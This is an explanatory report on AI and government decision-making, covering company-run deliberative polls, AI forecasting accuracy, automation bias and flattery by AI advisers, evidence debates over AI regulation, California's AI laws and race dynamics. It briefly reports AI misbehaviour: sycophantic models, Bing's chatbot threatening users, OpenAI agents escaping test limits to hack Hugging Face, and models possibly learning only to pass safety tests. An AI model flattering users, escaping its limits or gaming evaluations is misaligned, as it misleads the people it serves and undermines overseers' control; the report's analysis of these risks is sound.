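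A sponsor may also influence the answers. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that more participants in each country thought AI had had a positive impact after the 2023 forum than before it. They may have learned about real benefits, or the materials may have unintentionally swayed them. Stanford and outside experts help prepare the materials, as the advisory committees did in Texas. A stronger check would be to have a critic of the company write a second briefing and to give each version to a random half of the participants.

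In November 2025 Stanford ran a forum on AI agents for Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere, with 503 participants from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy to let agents do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if the agent had to ask for approval before acting. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, last updated in March 2026, lists the findings but doesn't list any decision that the companies changed.

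In another forum that month, 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed AI glasses and other wearable devices. The Americans mostly wanted individuals to decide how to use the devices in public, while the Indians slightly preferred to have the government decide. Meta says in its *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* that it briefs its product teams on the results. This shows that the information reaches people with authority, but not that they act on it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the full American results in June, including a comparison with a control group.

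The closest parallel to the Texas or Korean polls was an October 2025 deliberation on proposals from Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people, for instance in hiring or housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from the whole country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Even a perfect random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the Coloradans' answers could guide the state's legislators only where opinion was lopsided. Stanford does not report that Colorado or any other government had agreed to act on the results. In December, two members of Congress attended a symposium on public attitudes to AI that the Hoover Institution held with the lab.

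No regulator was waiting for the results of these AI polls, as one was for the Texas utilities' polls, and no one had made a public promise like Moon's. The companies choose the topics, decide what to do with the findings and report on whether they did it. Without running any polls itself, a government could require companies to consult informed samples of the public before releasing certain products and to explain any departure from the results. The Texas commission did something similar when it made consultation part of the utilities' planning.

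Stanford has announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of subjects. Its *Understanding AI Adoption* (2026) also describes plans for a July symposium to produce guidelines for building safe AI agents. The latest company forums in the list of AI polls on the same page are from November 2025.

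## Do people decide better with advice from AI systems?

Participants in Stanford's November 2025 forum were happy to let AI agents do low-risk tasks but were wary of using them in medicine or finance. An official with an AI adviser must also decide how far to rely on it. How good the decision is depends on the quality of the advice and on how the official uses it, and researchers know much more about the first.

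### The case for AI advisers

Many people who work on AI tools for better reasoning hold a version of the ignorance view. They argue that hardly anyone with power wants a catastrophic war or a technology that escapes human control, so either would probably result from a mistake, and better-informed leaders would make fewer mistakes. They also argue for starting early, because people who think they are right expect a good new method to confirm their views and are more willing to support it before they have seen its results.

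*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, by Ozzie Gooen, proposes AI systems that advise leaders, help organisations negotiate, and watch for corruption and lies. Gooen thinks organisations might then reach standards such as 99.99% honesty, which people can hardly meet without such help. If each member of a team of 20 has a 99% chance of staying honest for a year, the chance that all 20 do is 82%. For the team to reach 99.99%, each member would need a 99.9995% chance.

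One objection is that putting AI near the top of a government adds to the danger from AI. Gooen replies that a system can be useful without being dangerous, for instance if it flags misconduct but has no power to act. Another is that people will trust the tools too much. Gooen wants developers to be clear about the tools' limits and suspects that the benefits can outweigh the harm, but treats this as an empirical question. A reader also objects that leaders today need thousands of officials to inform them and carry out their orders, and those officials can obstruct a terrible idea. Gooen replies that the aim is to assist existing institutions, not dismantle them, but a government could use the same tools for either purpose.

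In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that AI advisers could help rivals cooperate. People would have to trust the advisers, the advisers would have to deserve that trust, and rivals' advisers would need enough common ground to accept one another's reasoning. If a race to build more capable AI endangered everyone, each adviser would warn its own side, and each side would know that the others had received the same warning.

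AI advisers can prevent a race between rivals only if the rivals' interests allow it. Suppose two countries get 10 each if both hold back and 0 each if both race, and a country that holds back alone gets −10. If a country that races alone gets 8, each should hold back when it is more than 83% sure that its rival will too, so advisers that raised both sides' confidence could prevent a race. If racing alone is worth 12, racing is better however sure each side is, and accurate advice would only make that clearer. Goldhaber has other concerns, including flattery, the biases of the companies that build the advisers, and the difficulty of checking whether advice is wise.

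*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) is more concerned with the ordinary failures of British government, where Laura Gilbert used to work. She recalls policies written overnight in Downing Street by "four blokes from the same school", and blames almost every failure on nobody asking the questions that would have exposed the flaws. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed the supervision of low- and medium-risk offenders to private companies and tied the companies' pay to reoffending. But the reoffending figures take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a particular company. The number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

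An AI adviser would probably have spotted the flaw in that payment scheme, but the ministry went ahead with the reform despite objections from probation staff. Gilbert's other example is a better case for AI. In 2022 the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", apparently without looking at sixty years of research on how labels affect people who have offended. An AI system could have summarised that research, including its mixed findings, in minutes. The minister might still have issued the order, which government sources presented as an end to "woke" language.

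### What AI changes about advice

AI makes analysis cheaper and faster. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. For one recent question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. AI can also tailor its answers to what someone asks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that a single probability is hard to use because decision-makers also want to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely. A panel of human forecasters is usually too slow and expensive to explore all the alternatives. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* describes a possible future in which people get a forecast as easily as a search result, then ask what would follow from each course of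 action.

In the earlier example, a perfect forecast of whether one foreign regulator would suspend the technology was worth only 9. If an AI system could perfectly forecast the decisions of several such regulators, and they all decided independently, the forecasts would be worth about 19 for five regulators and about 27 for ten. That is still less than the 34 from a safety test that is right 80% of the time, and real regulators copy one another, which would make the forecasts worth less. But many inexpensive forecasts could partly make up for the low value of each question that tournaments can score.

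AI advice does not change who has authority, what they want or how much they can read. A legislator with an excellent AI adviser still has one vote among hundreds, and a minister who has promised voters something still has to answer to them for it. AI advisers can reduce the attention a long report requires by summarizing it in a page, but they also make it easier for everyone else to send the minister more to read.

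### How accurate AI forecasts are

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, at least on questions that resolve within months. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July, reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

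Half of the test favours machines, because its "dataset" questions come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, where looking up a lot of history helps. Its "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. The Cassi system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions, the first AI system to do so.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute adjusts statistically for the two-year gap, but acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable over time. An AI system may also just copy market prices. When the institute showed these prices to an older model, GPT-4.5, the model's forecasts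 had a correlation of 0.994 with them. In a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, an AI system did no better than the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on those decisions.

A series of contests run by Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts, because professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer the same questions in the same season. A score of 0 means that the ten best bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means that they did worse:

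| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead over the bots has almost vanished. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so the bots may have been slightly ahead by then. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot over the summer. Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus as evidence that people were leading by a large margin, but the two 2026 contests no longer support that claim.

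The choice of bot matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, far behind the professionals, so a ministry that bought an average product would get much worse forecasts than it would expect from the headlines. The contests also provide little evidence of how well bots can predict whether a new technology will cause harm in ten years, since nobody has ten years of results from these systems.

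### People and AI together

People with an accurate AI adviser should do better than they would unaided, but not necessarily better than the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, as officials do. Combinations did better at creating things such as text.

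Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better to begin with. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who know a subject well can tell when the AI has made a mistake, but those who know it less well than the AI cannot, so they sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

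These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have become far more capable since. If the pattern holds, people will benefit more from the advice of better AI, but they will also perform increasingly worse than the AI would alone.

Trials with language models fit this pattern fairly well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but the doctors who could use it mostly did not take its advice.

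In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. Language models given the full scenario named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever methods they normally would. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. An official who asks an AI adviser about a problem they only partly understand could fail in the same way, although newer systems are better at asking for missing information.

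The evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast events with or without help from a language model. Those with help were roughly a quarter more accurate. An assistant instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates helped about as much as one instructed to follow superforecasters' methods, so talking a question through may be useful in itself. However, one unusual question had a large influence on the results.

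### Over-reliance, under-reliance and flattery

People rely too much on AI when they accept advice they should have rejected. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy also fell among the most experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

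AI advice can also make people less accurate in work that resembles policy analysis. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business case that they could solve only by noticing a conflict between spreadsheet figures and interview notes. GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, and consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better answers, but nobody had told them which kind of task they had.

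People can also rely too little on AI advice, as the doctors in the GPT-4 trial probably did. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-rays. An official who has read three newspaper articles about a technology, then consults an AI adviser that draws on the same articles, may likewise count the same evidence twice.

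Flattery from an AI system is hard to notice because it is pleasant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. A company that trains its systems on users' ratings therefore has a reason to keep some of the flattery.

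Officials may be especially exposed to this. Ministers often reveal the answer they want when they ask a question, and the Danish councillors misread figures about private schools with no AI involved. Suppose an AI adviser's safety warnings are right 90% of the time for the regulator in the earlier example. If the regulator always receives and heeds them, they are worth 47. If the adviser detects that the regulator hopes to approve and plays down half of its warnings at random, their value falls to 23.5, which is less than that of an honest adviser with 80% accuracy. The regulator could not detect this from the adviser's published test scores.

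### Judges and risk scores

Courts in several American states have given judges algorithmic advice for years, and researchers have measured the results. The tools are much simpler than a language model. They typically add up points for facts such as age and past convictions to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date. Judges see the score and usually a recommendation, and they may ignore both.

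Kentucky made a risk score a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson (2018) studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using data on more than a million cases. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without paying bail, but only 29% were. The law changed how judges set bail, but it increased releases only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits within a few years. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants rose a little.

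In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia who received scores for the risk of reoffending lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low scores when sentencing non-violent crimes. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that young people got high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often showed them leniency, considering young people less to blame.

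In making those lenient decisions, the judges had a goal that the score did not measure, and by their own standard they may have decided well. Someone who cares only about preventing crime would still call the decisions errors. The same could happen when a government asks an AI adviser for the policy with the highest economic benefit. Officials will depart from the advice for reasons such as fairness to a region, and an evaluator who looks only at the economic result will conclude that they ignored good advice.

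Judges can also depart from the advice because they overrate their own insight. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied cases where bail judges in one large city overrode the algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts that it lacked and reacted less to dramatic events.

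Overriding advice becomes harder to justify as the advice improves. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding helps only if the advice is wrong in more than half of the cases the person chooses to override. If the advice is wrong 30% of the time overall, the person has to find cases where errors are about 1.7 times as common as usual. At 10%, errors in those cases have to be five times as common as usual. An official who overrides advice that is right 90% of the time in a randomly chosen fifth of cases cuts the share of right decisions from 90% to 74%.

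Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received an algorithm's risk score in a randomly chosen part of 1,891 cases. The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, but letting the score decide alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. Whether a person should override an algorithm seems to depend on the person and the algorithm, and a court can find out only by recording the overrides and their outcomes.

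Even this evidence is incomplete, because a court learns whether a released defendant commits a crime but not whether a jailed one would have. Researchers have to estimate that by comparing lenient and strict judges. Still, judges make thousands of similar decisions, and the results are known within months. An official who consults an AI adviser about a new class of technology will have almost no similar decisions to compare.

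### Trials in government offices

Governments have mostly measured time saved. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot from the same period and did not find robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Both evaluations covered systems that are now two years old, and neither measured whether anyone made better decisions.

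A newer British pilot is closer to the subject. Nesta, a charity that promotes innovation, built a tool called Policy Atlas that finds and summarises evidence from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes several weeks of use on live policy questions by officials, including 40 people at the Department of Health and Social Care. Nesta collected feedback through usage data, online discussions and short interviews, which can show whether officials find the tool convenient. Without a comparison group, the pilot cannot show whether their advice to ministers improved.

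Officials also have to choose how to use AI tools, and their choice affects the answer. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a study in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed the same 63 United Nations texts in four ways. Officials' options range from pasting a document into a chat window to having a model process a whole archive automatically. The study found no technical criterion for choosing between them, because each trades off speed, cost, depth and human oversight differently. Two departments that analyse the same consultation by different methods may give ministers different accounts of what the public said without either making a mistake.

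Outsiders can see little of how AI advice affects government decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* draws on British and Swiss public records of government AI tools, but says these records give only a limited picture of the tools' influence. Bandola-Gill notes in *The End of Advisors?* that research has dealt mostly with the promise and risks of AI for policymaking, and much less with how advisers and civil servants use it. The record of forecasting platforms had the same gap, since forecasts were carefully counted but there was hardly any record of how they were used.

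Faster analysis may also just move the bottleneck. If AI helps scientists produce hypotheses faster than they can test them, testing and checking become the limit on progress.

The same would probably happen in policy, where the later stages are slower. A chemist with too many hypotheses can run the most promising experiment this month, while a ministry with too many well-argued options has to consult the people affected, find money, win a vote and wait years for results. AI could speed up some checking, such as looking for errors in a cost estimate. But the British probation contracts failed partly because the reoffending figures took two years to arrive, a delay no adviser can shorten.

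The backlog could also make decisions worse. Lobby groups can use the same tools to write longer and more persuasive submissions, and the officials Feldman and March described already asked for reports they didn't read. If a minister can consider only five options, how somebody chose those five matters more than whether the department could have produced fifty.

### The adoption gap

AI advice can improve government decisions only if officials use it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argued that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in its use of AI. Agencies had few technical staff, old computer systems and slow rules for buying software. Employees who tried something new took a risk and gained little if it worked. One agency wanted a popular AI coding tool but had to choose another because the tool's maker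 did not plan to go through the government's lengthy security approval process.

The figures behind this argument were rough. *The AI Adoption Gap* cites a late-2024 survey of 839 people who make technology decisions for public bodies and similar organisations. In that survey, 12% said their organisation had adopted generative AI, while in another, more than 28% of American adults said they used it at work. The real gap may be smaller, because the first figure is for adoption by organisations and the second is for use by individuals, some of whom use AI without telling their managers.

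Vaintrob expected the gap in AI capability between companies and governments to widen even if governments' lag in years stayed the same. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and an agency is always two years behind companies. When the companies' systems are rated 4, the agency's are rated 1. A year later the ratings are 8 and 2, so the difference has grown from 3 to 6. Companies could then outmatch the officials who regulate them, much as the executive branch's experts outmatched members of Congress in the 1960s.

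Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, from April 2026, finds that adoption has sped up but is concentrated in a few large agencies. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* concludes that the efficiency drive Elon Musk led in early 2025 did little to remove the main obstacles to adoption and may have made it harder.

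Vaintrob wants governments to adopt AI both quickly and safely. An agency that adopts AI gradually can test it and train its staff, whereas one that waits for a crisis may buy whatever is available and skip the safeguards. Vaintrob thinks the best measures serve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff who can judge a product before the agency relies on it. One reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* thought it should have covered the dangers of its proposals more fully, beginning with government dependence on AI systems. The mammography results suggest that dependence is a reasonable worry even when the users are experts.

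Pessimists doubt that the advice will be good enough to adopt. In the discussion of *AI for Epistemics*, another Forethought article, one pessimist argues that AI improves quickly in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, but has been surprisingly unhelpful in fields such as long-term strategy and economics. This person cannot give an AI system a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy verdict on it.

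Forethought partly agrees. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, it expects AI to soon do much of the work of building better reasoning tools, and thinks the harder problems will then be trust and finding ground truth to check the tools against. Both are easier in forecasting, where outcomes show who was right and a good record can earn users' trust. On conceptual questions, training a system on the answers people like could make it more persuasive instead of more accurate. Forethought also worries that a mediocre tool that wins trust early could keep it by recommending itself, and wants outsiders to be able to audit such tools.

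The recent results on forecasting elections and wars are evidence against the broader version of the pessimists' claim, because these subjects are outside mathematics and coding. The results are consistent with the narrower version, because forecasts get scored. Much of the advice officials want, such as whether a rule is worth its cost, never gets scored. A good record may also earn less trust than Forethought hopes, since intelligence analysts rarely cited a prediction market that had one.

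### Which old failures AI advice could repair

AI advisers would most plausibly help by making advice faster and better suited to the decision. The Office of Technology Assessment's reports took two years on average, and many included little about what each option would cost or how it might go wrong. An AI system can draft an analysis of those costs and risks within a day, revise it when the bill changes, and answer a committee aide's question about a particular state. Staff would still need to check the work, but they could do so before the vote.

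Ordinary legislators might gain the most. Few could request a study from the office, and most depend on party leaders to tell them what is in a bill. An AI system that reads the whole bill and explains how it affects a member's district would weaken that dependence, if members used it. On the interests view, leaders might respond by limiting the time between publishing a bill and voting on it.

AI could also help officials weigh evidence. It could give every study's sample size, which people in the earlier experiments handled better than confidence intervals, and point out when two studies use the same data. It would have to do this whether or not the official liked the findings, because flattery would do the most damage here.

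Failures that came from routines and incentives look much harder to repair. US cities dropped new messages that had worked, even though their staff remembered the results correctly, because sending them was nobody's job. If the regulator heeded a 90% accurate adviser's warnings only as often as those cities kept new messages, the adviser would be worth about 5 instead of 47. Missile defence advocates rejected an assessment because of its conclusion, and they would have found it even easier to dismiss one from a model built by a company that they distrusted or that the government was supposed to regulate. If each party used its own adviser instead, Congress would have more competing experts but still no trusted judge between them.

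## Is missing information what holds back the governance of advanced AI?

AI advisers supply information and analysis, so they help most where governments lack these. But a government may understand what advanced AI is likely to do and still be divided over how much risk to accept. Its leaders may also agree that the world should slow AI development, yet think it foolish to do so alone. Better advice does not directly resolve either problem.

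### How forecasts of AI progress fared

Governments have certainly lacked good forecasts of AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

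| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

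Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both tests. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

These misses are less independent than they look. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who guessed that it would fade was then wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. AI has so far had little effect on employment and economic output, as most forecasters expected.

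Even so, the errors could have misled a government badly. Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, so a ministry that planned to have its rules ready by then would have been more than three years late.

Company leaders' forecasts were among the best, even though they profit from excitement about AI. Heavily discounting those forecasts would have made officials' expectations less accurate, though officials usually have good reason to discount what an interested party tells them. Todd suggests a lighter discount, since someone who assumed that whatever the leaders predicted for the next six months would take between six and 18 months would have done pretty well.

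AI forecasters may reduce this kind of ignorance, since they now match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. But Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that nobody yet knows how well they perform on less traditional questions, including the conditional ones a government would need to ask before deciding whether to license AI developers.

### Acting before the evidence is in

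Even with a forecast of what AI will be able to do, governments still don't know how much harm it will cause. The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote for governments in 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before they are ready. Collingridge described much the same dilemma in 1980, but fast progress in AI leaves less time between acting too early and acting too late.

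Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers addressed this problem in a 2024 article, and an expanded group published a later version in *Science* in 2025. The 2024 article argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy". It also called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Such caution is reasonable because a licensing system aimed at the wrong danger could shut out small companies for years without making anyone safer.

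Critics think demands for evidence often serve to delay action. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare recent statements about AI with old ones about tobacco, such as a cancer doctor's advice to Congress in 1965 to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". They also say that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the article did not disclose these ties. The 17 authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations.

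The comparison with tobacco is limited because researchers had counted the deaths of a great many smokers by 1965, while nobody has comparable data on AI disasters. The claim that the evidence is inconclusive can therefore be a fair description of what is known about AI, whoever makes it, even if it was a delaying tactic in the tobacco debate.

Casper and colleagues make the better argument that the existing evidence tends to be too reassuring. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened, so outside researchers learned little from it. Harms that are easy to measure, such as openly prejudiced answers, get more attention than subtle ones. Some accidents also have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and that record led engineers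 to neglect warnings.

Casper and colleagues propose separating substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner. They list 15 process measures for AI, including registers of powerful models, outside risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and Britain and the United States one each.

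The earlier arithmetic supports this distinction. With a 30% risk of harm, the regulator had too little evidence to delay the technology and would have approved it. But a safety test that was right 80% of the time was worth 34, so requiring it would have made sense at any cost below that, even though a ban would not. Casper and colleagues call the risk of extra paperwork "practically negligible", which is true only if somebody reads the documents and can act on them.

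The two camps therefore agree more than they seem to. Bommasani's group also wanted a registry, incident reports and monitoring, but did not specify a role for regulators in them. The camps still disagree about who should have to produce the evidence and whether the law should compel them to.

An incident in July 2026 supplied some of the missing information. Several OpenAI agents broke out of the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt, and the incident is far from proof that AI will cause a catastrophe. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow AI progress. The other is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part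 of their training to improve safety.

More incidents and more disclosure may not settle how dangerous advanced AI systems are. Cotra points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish test results, but training may have taught their models only to pass the tests. Governments cannot solve this problem by asking for documents, because the science needed to measure this tendency does not exist yet.

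### A veto and a law in California

California's attempts to regulate the most advanced AI show how ignorance gets mixed with disagreement about values. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued developers that failed to take reasonable care to prevent disasters.

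Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it in September and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

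Supporters and opponents of the bill had much the same information, and both sides included prominent AI researchers. They disagreed partly about how likely an AI disaster was, and partly about how much a government should sacrifice to prevent something that has never happened.

Newsom then asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a study. All three also co-wrote the 2025 article in *Science*. In June 2025 their group recommended more disclosure, outside assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built much of this into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September. Large developers now have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Unlike the old bill, the law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

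The study clearly influenced the law's contents, a rare case of something close to instrumental use. It is less clear that evidence about the danger changed Newsom's mind. No AI disaster had occurred in the meantime, and the new law still singled out developers by the size of their models and their revenue, although Newsom had criticised the old bill for its focus on size. The biggest change was in what the state required of the companies. On the interests view, Newsom signed because the companies had less to lose. Casper and colleagues' distinction allows a more charitable reading, in which evidence too weak to justify the first bill was enough to justify a law mostly about disclosure.

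When people disagree about values, new evidence can bring them to agree on a decision only if it points strongly one way. Suppose two legislators both think a technology has a 25% chance of causing harm and will otherwise bring a benefit they value at 100. One values the harm at −200 and would approve the technology at any risk below 33%. The other values it at −400 and would approve only below 20%. They will agree if a study moves the risk estimate to 10% or 50%, but they will still disagree if it moves the estimate to 30%. A deliberative poll could show how heavily informed citizens would weigh the harm, but no government was waiting for the results of the recent polls on AI.

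People can also disagree about whether to pause AI development while agreeing on the facts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone could accept every fact in the essay and still prefer a pause because they fear a loss of control more than a Chinese lead.

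### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reproduced a joint statement on AI that automates AI research. The statement warns that progress could outrun people's ability to control the results, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The people behind it, who include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, do not seem to lack information about the danger.

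A simple game shows why knowing about a danger may not be enough. Two countries each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. The table gives the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

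Now suppose researchers discover that racing is more dangerous than anyone thought, so that each country gets only 1.5 when both race, and both governments believe the finding. Both continue to race, because 1.5 is still more than the 1 a country gets by holding back alone. In decision theory, the finding therefore has no value to either government, even though it is true and important.

Worse news can change countries' incentives without leading them both to hold back. If mutual racing pays only 0.5, a country that expects its rival to race should hold back and take 1. But a country that expects its rival to hold back should still race and take 4, so each wants the other to give way. Racing is the better choice if a country thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of holding back. Reassuring a government about its rival's peaceful intentions could therefore make it more likely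 to race.

Mutual restraint becomes stable only when racing alone is worth less than 3. News about the danger of building the technology at all could bring this about. Suppose a country that races alone gets 4 if everything goes well and 0 if it loses control of its own AI. The chance of losing control would have to be above 25%, and both governments would have to believe it. Even then, if mutual racing were worth more than 1, each government would need some confidence that the other would also hold back.

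With verification, restraint could be stable even if the news about the risks were less frightening. Suppose two countries agree to hold back, and inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheating country early enough for the other to start racing as well. With the original payoffs, a country that cheats gets 4 if it isn't caught and 2 if it is, for an average of 4 − 2d. This is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint if inspectors catch more than half of cheats. The finding that cut the payoff from mutual racing to 1.5 becomes useful with verification, because it lowers the average to 4 − 2.5d, and inspectors then need to catch only more than 40%.

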